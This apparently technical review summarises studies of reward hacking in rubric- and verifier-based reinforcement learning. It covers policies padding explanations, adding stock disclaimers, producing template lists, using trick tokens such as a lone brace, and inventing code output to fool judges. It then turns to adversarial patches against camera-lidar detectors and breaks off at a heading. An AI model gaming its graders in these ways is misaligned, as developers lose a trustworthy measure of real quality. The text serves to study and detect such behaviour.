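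In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on rubrics with about 26 criteria per question and measured how much of the gain in reward was real.

### The reward, the judges and the panel

If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge credits it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

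An answer that earns credit for criteria weighted 5 and 2 but misses one weighted 3 scores 0.7. Rubrics can also have negative weights for things an answer should avoid, but all the weights in this training data were positive.

The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter language model. Mahmoud and colleagues trained it with GRPO in four separate runs, using either medical or science questions and either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A reference panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) took no part in training and served as the held-out grader. This table compares each judge's verdicts on the untrained policy's answers with the panel's majority vote:

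| Judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These percentages are shares of all verdicts. The share of credits that are wrong is much higher, because most criteria fail. On the untrained policy's medical answers, the panel approved criteria carrying about a quarter of the total weight. If the panel approves 25 criteria in 100, GPT-4o-mini credits about 18 of those and 10 others, so roughly 36% of its credits are wrong. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives 18%.

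The panel makes mistakes too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts' verdicts on about 3,200 medical and 3,200 science criteria, using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong judge agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so when it disagrees with the panel, it isn't clear which is right.

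### How many new credits were wrong

To separate real learning from exploitation, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria that the policy had just started to get credit for. They tested the policy every 25 training steps on 300 questions. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training judge credits criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous test, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

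$$\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

where the sums cover every criterion of every question. Here is an invented example for a question about a painkiller:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, previous test | Judge, current test | Panel members who approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the maximum daily dose | 5 | No | Yes | 0 |
| Lists three side effects | 3 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Advises seeing a doctor if pain persists | 2 | No | Yes | 3 |
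| Explains the risk of alcohol | 4 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the first, so the exploitation rate is 50%. The credit for side effects doesn't count as wrong because one panel member approves, and the credit for alcohol doesn't count because it isn't new.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rates for two larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% on medical questions with the weak judge and rose by about 25 percentage points. Each configuration had only one training run.

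The starting rate in medicine is close to the 36% that the judge's ordinary errors would produce, so the rise in the rate is better evidence of hacking than the rate itself. In science, ordinary errors would produce about 43%, well below the observed 63%, so at the first test the new credits were already less reliable than the judge's average credit.

The rate can also rise because correct new credits become rarer. If a policy gains 60 correct and 40 wrong credits early on, then 20 correct and 40 wrong later, the rate rises from 40% to 67% although the number of wrong credits stays the same. Real progress did slow in these runs. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450. But the number of wrong credits also grew, and the training judge's reward kept rising after the panel's levelled off.

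HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, provides a check independent of the training judge and the panel. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The untrained policy scored 0.214. Training with the weak judge raised the score to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450. Training with the weak judge thus improved the policy's answers before the policy began to exploit the judge.

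### Three types of error in steady proportions

If training had found one especially weak point in the judge, one type of error should have taken over. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues classified all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs into three types:

| Type of error | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a side effect and its treatment, and the answer gives only the side effect |
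| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a warning against driving, and the answer says only that the drug causes drowsiness |
| Matches too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks how plasma volume changes in pregnancy, and the answer says only that the blood changes |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. The policy obtained more wrong credits of every type, which is evidence against it mainly exploiting one flaw. When a policy does find a trick that reliably fools its verifier, nearly all the undeserved reward soon comes from that trick, as happened with the lone opening brace that fooled Huang and colleagues' mathematics verifier.

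However, the split is even partly because of how the errors were grouped. Each type has two subtypes, and the subtypes' shares range from about 3% (accepting too few items in a list) to 32.9% (accepting only one of two required elements).

More importantly, the types describe the judge's mistake, not the criterion or the policy's behaviour. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence and was told to leave out the topic and content. A smaller model then sorted the explanations. Suppose that late in training every wrong credit came from criteria about seeing a doctor. Some of those criteria would also require a reason, some answers would only imply the advice, and others would mention doctors in another context. The shares of all three types could still stay the same even though the policy was exploiting a single kind of criterion.

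Vague writing alone could also produce all three types, because a vague sentence on the right topic may satisfy half of one criterion, imply what a second asks for and loosely match a third. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82.0% of the time. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and kept the required content, the rate was 93.1%, only 11 percentage points higher. For the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the difference was 25 points, but it still gave credit 69.8% of the time when the required content was missing.

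In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit for asking.

### Which criteria the policy learned to meet

We need to sort the results by criterion to see whether training favours particular criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for the medical run with the strong judge, although they counted all credits rather than only wrong ones. The table's last column multiplies the weight of each kind of criterion by its improvement to give its contribution to the total gain of 13.5 percentage points.

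| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Contribution to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| Constraint (something to avoid) | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |
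| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |

Disclaimers carried only a twelfth of the weight but contributed more than a fifth of the gain. They are easy to add because much the same sentence about seeing a doctor fits almost any medical question. Specific statements, which require knowledge, still contributed the most because they make up half the rubric.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the same answers. On difficult HealthBench questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. Almost all the disagreement came from GPT-4o-mini giving credit that Sonnet refused. The reverse happened on at most 3.1% of criteria.

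Late in training, the policy's answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Yang and colleagues point out that some criteria, such as "well-organized", recur in many rubrics. A policy that learns one template for such a criterion can get the reward on every question where it appears, while a trick specific to the plasma criterion works on very few. A criterion's influence on training may depend on how often it recurs as well as on its weight in each rubric.

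How soon a policy finds an exploit also seems to depend on whether the exploit accompanies good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for one irrelevant feature to a rubric judge's score in each of eight runs. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

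For each of the six, they used only the first 60 steps to compare the odds of the feature appearing in successful answers with its odds in unsuccessful ones. The ratio was just over 0.5 in the two runs with self-praise, where hacking began after step 450, and between 0.9 and 1.1 in the three runs where hacking began before step 120. A feature that often accompanies good answers is reinforced along with them, even before the policy benefits much from the bonus. Safety disclaimers are probably reinforced this way too, since careful medical answers often contain them.

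### What the rubrics left out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this in the medical run with the strong judge. The three panel models compared the trained and untrained policies' answers to 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they didn't.

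The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics help explain this pattern. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. Answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. On a given question, answers that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims, but not a higher share of incorrect claims. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

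Listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) gives an example from diagnosis coding, in which an answer lists the external cause of an injury as the principal diagnosis. The coding rules forbid this, but the answer meets all four criteria because the rubric requires only that the code appear. The modules share this blind spot, so the error can't be attributed to any one of them, as with the repeated composition of the bread shelf pictures.

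The size of the loss is less certain. The judges without rubrics had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which probably lowered the trained policy's ratings. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects there to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but these judges saw no rubrics, and the policy had trained on the other set. A likelier reason is that the policy's answers became only 1.7 times as long on HealthBench questions, compared with 2.8 times on the original questions.

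The stronger judge still reduced the loss of quality. According to GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

### Changing how the criteria combine

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets an answer make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easy ones. Its experiments trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

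Before any training, the experimenters edited the untrained model's answers to see what the reward would pay for. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then trained policies with the same criteria combined in different ways:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
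| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The all-or-nothing groups work as gates. If a group contains an emergency referral and a reminder to drink water, an answer scores only if it includes both. Suppose the policy includes the referral 10% of the time and the reminder 50% of the time, independently, and each has a weight of 0.5. If the grader added the two scores, always including the reminder would raise the expected reward by 0.25. With the gate, it raises the expected reward by only 0.05, because the probability of earning the full point goes from 5% to 10%.

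Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without changing the criteria, so the combining rule clearly contributed to the loss. But a single score for the whole list did slightly better, so a strict gate isn't essential. Even the best reward left appropriateness far below its level before training. The remaining loss may come partly from what the rubrics leave out, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest, and partly from adding the groups' scores together, which still lets extra material earn reward.

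In the experiments, preferences without a rubric also depended on the judge. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in only 1.2%. In writing, both strongly preferred the trained model.

Yang and colleagues kept the weighted sum but removed a random part of each rubric at every training step, using the same remaining criteria for all answers to a question. A template that satisfies one criterion then adds nothing to the score when that criterion is removed. Removing about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The peak scores changed much less, so the method mainly limited the later decline.

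The improvement was uneven across criteria. In medicine, the share of criteria met rose over training from 31.3% to 44.0% for the patient's context, but only from 35.4% to 35.9% for communication. In science, the gain was 14 points for criteria that required comparisons and 4 points for those that required examples. This suggests that ordinary training had neglected the more demanding criteria.

Yang and colleagues also tried a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ most. The stronger judge's score in medicine fell to 27.0%, below the score with the plain sum, and 42.2% of criteria received undeserved credit, compared with 40.4% with the plain sum. They suspect that the criteria with the most varied verdicts are often the ones the policy is learning to game. In the translation experiments, variance determined which module had the most influence, and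 this method strengthens that effect by design.

### A stopping signal without a judge

Running a panel of three large models throughout training takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that takes less, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how likely the policy has become, given only the question, to write the answers it would write if it were also given the rubric.

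At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions. It then calculates the average log-probability per token of those answers twice, once with only the question ($\ell_{\text{question}}$) and once with the rubric as well ($\ell_{\text{rubric}}$). The gap is the average of

$$\ell_{\text{question}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}$$

over all the answers. If the two values are −1.2 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3, which means that seeing the rubric makes each token about 1.35 times as probable on average. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has absorbed more of what the rubric asks for.

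The signal works because answers written with access to the rubric satisfy it much better. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers never reached 0.4. Learning to meet the rubric's criteria should make the answers written with access to it more probable under the policy, but learning phrases that only fool the judge should not.

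In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, this happened midway through training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, choosing the checkpoint by the gap had a modest practical benefit. It lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

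The gap can't show which criteria the policy is exploiting or whether the rubric omits something important. With the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have continued training. By then, the panel models preferred the untrained policy's medical answers when judging without the rubric.

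## Verifiers given one known fault each

In the rubric experiments, a panel of stronger models had to serve as the ground truth, and the panel made mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true reward of every answer exactly. The experimenters gave the verifier one known fault at a time, trained the same language model against each faulty version, and tracked the true reward during training.

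### Explaining an access-control decision

The task is to explain why a security gate allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent, such as sending an email. The gate uses ten features of the request, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and the number of earlier violations. It applies the first matching rule in an ordered list.

Each feature has only a few values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, and a program can store the gate's decision on all of them. To test whether a set of features explains a decision, the program holds those features fixed and varies all the others. If the decision never changes, the set is sufficient. A minimal reason is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any one of its features were removed. Ten features make only 1,024 sets, so the program can find every minimal reason for a decision.

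The true reward combines two quantities. Precision, $P$, is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal reason. Recall, $R$, is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, taking whichever minimal reason it covers best. The reward is

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

### Seven faults and how to measure them

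Each damaged verifier departs from this calculation in one place:

| Verifier | Fault |
|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Checks only whether the explanation states the right decision |
| Sufficiency | Checks how far the cited features settle the decision, however many there are |
| Recall-only | Ignores precision |
| Noisy | Misreads each feature as cited or not cited with a fixed probability |
| Coarse | Can't tell related features apart, such as three flags about the data in the request |
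| Outdated | Uses a copy of the gate with one rule missing |
| Language-model judge | Relies on a language model, not a program, to pick out the cited features |

The experimenters audited the verifiers on explanations written from templates, so they needed no policy. Their main measure was selection error, the fraction of pairs of explanations with different true rewards in which the verifier scores the worse one higher. A tie counts as half an error, and random guessing gives a selection error of 0.5.

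For example, the gate blocked an intern's email, and a policy trained on the sufficiency check cited eight features in its explanation, of which only three mattered. Suppose that those three form one minimal reason, and that an invented rival explanation cites just two of them:

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | True reward | Sufficiency | Recall-only | Outcome-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
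| Padded (eight features) | 0.375 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Partial (two features) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 (invented) | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The partial explanation is better, but the sufficiency and recall-only checks both prefer the padded one. The outcome-only check ties them.

The second measure is the signed gap, the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. A verifier is optimistic if the gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. For the padded explanation alone, the sufficiency check's score is 0.45 above the true reward.

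### What the policy learned from each fault

The policy was Qwen3-4B. After preliminary training on example explanations, its true reward on held-out gates was 0.731. The experimenters then trained it for 150 steps against each verifier, using group-relative advantages like GRPO's. They audited the verifiers once on a single gate and again on the gates used for training. The signed gaps below come from the second audit. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two separate runs.

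| Verifier | Selection error, first audit | Selection error, second audit | Signed gap | True reward after training | Steps without a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Outcome-only | 0.504 | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.132 | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Noisy (5%) | 0.043 | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
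| Noisy (15%) | 0.143 | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Noisy (30%) | 0.308 | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse | 0.030 | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated | 0.042 | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | n/a | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

The policy hacked the sufficiency and recall-only checks by padding its explanations with extra cited features. In the first sufficiency run, the check's own score ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. The explanations also got shorter, so a developer watching only their length would have missed the padding. The recall-only check's score ended at 0.974, against a true reward of 0.692.

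The outcome-only check had the highest selection error, but the policy didn't hack it. Nearly every explanation already stated the right decision, so the check usually gave full marks to every explanation in a group, including many that didn't deserve them. In 137 of the 150 steps, this left no differences in reward for the policy to learn from.

Heavy noise left the true reward about as low as the sufficiency check did. This wasn't reward hacking, though, because the noisy verifier's scores ended below the true reward and the policy didn't learn to pad. A developer therefore can't tell from final quality alone whether a policy has exploited a verifier or just learned badly from it.

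Training on the language-model judge did no measurable harm, although the experimenters had informally expected the policy to hack it. At the start of training, the judge gave an average score of 0.884 to explanations worth 0.731, but the audit found that it mostly ranked explanations correctly. This is only one run, and the judge only had to identify the cited features while a program did the rest, whereas the Gaia2 judge had to decide whether a whole message was right.

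### Undeserved credit within reach

A policy can exploit a flaw only if some of its outputs earn more undeserved credit than others. The experimenters fitted a simple formula to this idea:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Here damage is how far the true reward ended below the exact verifier's average of 0.871, $s$ is the selection error, and $u$ is the share of steps that gave a signal. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives $1.81 \times 0.209 \times 0.547 = 0.21$, close to the actual 0.20. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual 0.16. The experimenters fitted $\beta$ after these runs, so the close match for sufficiency isn't a successful prediction.

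"Damage" here also includes improvement that never happened. For example, the sufficiency run ended 0.20 below the exact verifier's average but only 0.06 below its own starting point.

The damage recurred in the replication but was smaller. Across ten runs with a rewritten training program and two small models, the sufficiency check did between 0.017 and 0.096 damage, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. Changing the number and precision of the trained weights didn't explain the difference. Optimistic faults again did more damage per unit of selection error than pessimistic ones, though the size of that difference was very uncertain. A second outcome-only run did about as much damage (0.094) as the matching sufficiency run (0.093), so a policy that gets almost no signal can still drift.

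One of the two models, Phi-3.5-mini, lost only 0.017 at first but 0.087 after longer preliminary training. A policy may therefore need a certain level of skill before it can exploit a flaw. No model in the study had more than about four billion parameters, so it is unclear what a much more capable policy would find.

Other experiments with planted faults also suggest that exploitation depends on how easily the policy can reach the fault. Wang and colleagues added bonuses for irrelevant features to a rubric judge's scores. Their policy never exploited two of the eight bonuses, one for blessing phrases in an instruction-following task and one for a particular format in medical answers. They suspect this was because the policy rarely produced those features to begin with. In the instruction-following task, the policy discovered a format bonus but took longer to exploit it fully. When asked directly,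 it could produce the right format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. In one run, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and in another, any answer containing "python". The policy trained in the first run mostly kept doing the sums correctly and added the word. The policy trained in the second wrote Python code and made up the code's output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6% for the two runs, compared with 85.6% for training on a correct verifier.

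To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage that outputs with a given trigger phrase would have received from a correct verifier. If this average was negative and the phrase was common at the start, training with the faulty verifier usually made accuracy collapse. If the average was negative but the phrase was rare, the phrase tended to disappear before the policy could exploit it. If the average was positive, accuracy tended to stop improving too early but did not collapse.

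They also found that a verifier with fewer errors can do more harm. One version accepted any answer within a set distance of the right one, above or below. When they allowed errors on only one side, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the policy ended up less accurate. The policy probably learned from the one-sided rule to guess consistently too high or too low.

Pessimistic faults, which make the verifier reject correct answers, were less harmful. When the verifier rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums as usual, though with a delay.

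### Several flaws in one judge

Each run in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* had a single fault, so the study can't show how much training would exploit each module if several were faulty. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) comes closer by studying 14 competing tricks for fooling the same judge, such as answering with a lone brace or writing only "Thought process:".

Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each trick and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two to get the trick's exposure, the number of undeserved rewards it would earn per training step:

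$$\text{exposure} = 256 \times \text{rate of production} \times \text{rate of acceptance}$$

where 256 is the number of answers per step. Suppose the policy produces trick A in 2% of its answers and trick B in 0.5%, and the judge accepts A 61% of the time and B 90%. A's exposure is 3.1 and B's is 1.2, so the policy should exploit A first, although B fools the judge more reliably.

A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against seven judges exploited at least one trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the trick that took hold first was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs, and it was the trick the policy had produced most often in two. Exposure also correctly predicted the outcome of six further runs, each with two competing tricks.

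The policy first adopted the trick that was easiest to reach, but it didn't always keep it. In four runs, the judge accepted the less exposed trick more readily, and in three of them that trick had replaced the first one by step 300. Once nearly every answer in a group uses the same trick, the group's average reward approaches that trick's acceptance rate, so only something the judge accepts more often earns a positive advantage.

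Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only success in its group and gets a large advantage. On easy problems, correct answers already earned most of the reward.

Before these runs, Lyu and colleagues trained the policy on examples of the tricks, because the original policy had produced any of the 14 in only 19 of about 175,000 answers and exploited none of them within 300 steps. The tricks also competed within one judge that gave a single pass/fail reward. For a composite grader, a developer might multiply exposure by each module's influence, but nobody has tested that here.

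### Why audits go stale

Exposure depends on what the policy produces, so a measurement from before training can become outdated. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how an improving policy can make a good module look bad, so repeating the audit later may not help.

Suppose a mathematics answer succeeds only if the final number is correct and boxed, and one module checks for the box. To audit this module, the developer samples new answers from the policy and measures how well the module's scores separate successes from failures. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

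The failures are a mixture. Some have no box, which the module should notice, but others have a box with the wrong number in it, which is another module's job. If $q$ is the share of failures that have a box, the AUC is

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ compares successes with unboxed failures and $A_{\text{cross}}$ compares them with boxed failures. Since the module can't judge the number, $A_{\text{cross}}$ should be about 0.5.

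Cieślak and Łubiński measured these quantities for a policy that learned from pairs of better and worse answers to school mathematics problems:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful answers | 30.2% | 64.7% |
| Answers with a box | 42% | 98% |
| Failures with a box ($q$) | 16% | 96% |
| AUC against unboxed failures | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| AUC against boxed failures | 0.507 | 0.489 |
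| AUC in the overall audit | 0.919 | 0.506 |

The box checker was almost perfect throughout, but its audit score fell to chance because the policy had nearly stopped forgetting the box. Even a flawless checker's score would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.52. A developer who used this audit late in training to find the weakest module would probably pick the one whose requirement the policy had mastered.

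The audit can also score a worse module above a better one. In an engine-design task, a learned feasibility checker had an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 0.966 and an $A_{\text{cross}}$ of 0.519, while an exact checker had 1 and 0.5. When 97% of failed designs were feasible, the learned checker's audit score was 0.532 and the exact checker's was 0.515. The learned checker scored higher because its outputs happened to contain a little information about the other requirement, on mass.

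Retraining the module in response can make it much worse. Cieślak and Łubiński tried this with checkers for signal-processing designs that had to meet time and memory limits. The original checkers separated valid designs from invalid ones perfectly. After they were retrained on the improved policy's outputs, with overall success as the label, their AUC on the original policy's designs fell to about 0.9 for neural networks and to between 0.52 and 0.57 for models built from decision trees. When the retrained checkers helped choose the best of 16 designs, more of the chosen designs broke the limits.

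Using the correct labels didn't always prevent this, because the improved policy produced so few invalid designs to learn from. Adding designs from the original policy did prevent it. The same remedy works for audits, as the developer can keep old failures and test each module on the kind it is supposed to catch. Relying on fresh outputs takes more labeling. With $q$ at 96%, a developer would have to label about 25 failures to find one without a box.

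The formula applies only to audits that use overall success as the standard. A developer with trusted labels for each requirement can avoid the problem. The experiments also used small checkers and did not repeatedly retrain any module during reinforcement learning.

Verifiers may also become less accurate as policies improve. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Neither model was trained against the verifier, and Gupta and Joshi regard the evidence on verifiers with reference answers as thin. The rising exploitation rate on medical rubrics may be another sign of declining accuracy. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring how often the verifier wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training.

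### Testing gains with a held-out grader

*No Free Checker* proposes a similar test for robots, with a panel of held-out verifiers. At each checkpoint, the developer takes the attempts that the training verifier passed and records how many the panel rejects. Scoring the first and last checkpoints with both graders also shows how much of the gain is real:

$$\frac{\text{gain according to the panel}}{\text{gain according to the training verifier}}$$

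If the training verifier's average rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and the panel's from 0.48 to 0.58, the ratio is 0.25, meaning the panel's gain is a quarter of the training verifier's. A negative ratio means the panel's average fell while the policy's reward rose. The survey recommends reporting both gains as well, because the ratio is unreliable when the training verifier's gain is small.

A held-out grader is useful partly because a verifier's stated margin of error may no longer hold after training. Some robot verifiers come with a margin calculated from a batch of attempts with known outcomes, so that the true result falls within it, say, 90% of the time. This guarantee assumes later attempts resemble that batch. Training against the verifier breaks that assumption, and even if the developer recalculates the margin, it can fail again after the next round of training.

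Even without such training, a verifier's accuracy depends on the input. One verifier in the survey was eight percentage points less accurate on videos generated by a simulator than on recordings of the same tasks. The survey found that robotics researchers had not yet measured how far a policy can exploit a learned verifier before the verifier's score no longer reflects performance on the task.

Held-out graders can fail too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained on judges that reason before giving a verdict also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to check them.

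A developer who looks only at the total score from a good held-out grader can also miss a hack. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested six versions of its model on five real access-control policies that none of them had trained on. The version that had learned to pad got the highest average score, 0.779, although the differences between versions were within the margin of error. It cited nearly everything, which raised its recall to 0.965 and lowered its precision only slightly, so the padding was visible in the recall figure but not in the combined score.

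## Adversarial patches against camera and lidar detectors

In the experiments with planted faults, the researchers knew which part of the verifier was wrong. Security research on self-driving cars allows similar control. Many of these cars combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Researchers can corrupt one input, leave the other correct and measure how badly the combined detector fails.

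A common way to corrupt the camera input is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a neural network err on pictures containing it. To design one, researchers run the network on many pictures that contain the patch and repeatedly adjust the patch's colours to lower the network's scores for nearby objects. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, designed a single patch that hid vehicles from a camera-and-lidar detector 64% of the time. Patches of random noise in the same places never did, which shows that the optimization is essential.

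### Cascaded and feature-level fusion

A camera records colour and texture but not distance. Lidar records a cloud of 3D points, one for each place where a laser pulse hit something. A detector uses these data to produce a 3D box for each object, with a category and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

A cascaded detector uses the two inputs in sequence. In Frustum-PointNet, an image detector first draws a 2D box around each car. The box marks a region of space that widens with distance from the camera. A second network then looks only at the lidar points in that region and fits a 3D box to them. If the image detector misses a car, the lidar points on that car have no effect.

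In feature-level fusion, one network turns the camera image into features, which are numbers describing what is in each part of the scene, and another network does the same for the lidar points. The detector merges the two sets of features, and a final network produces the boxes. This is a form of learned fusion, but it combines features instead of finished scores. Other systems run two complete detectors and combine only their results.

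### An attack through the less useful input

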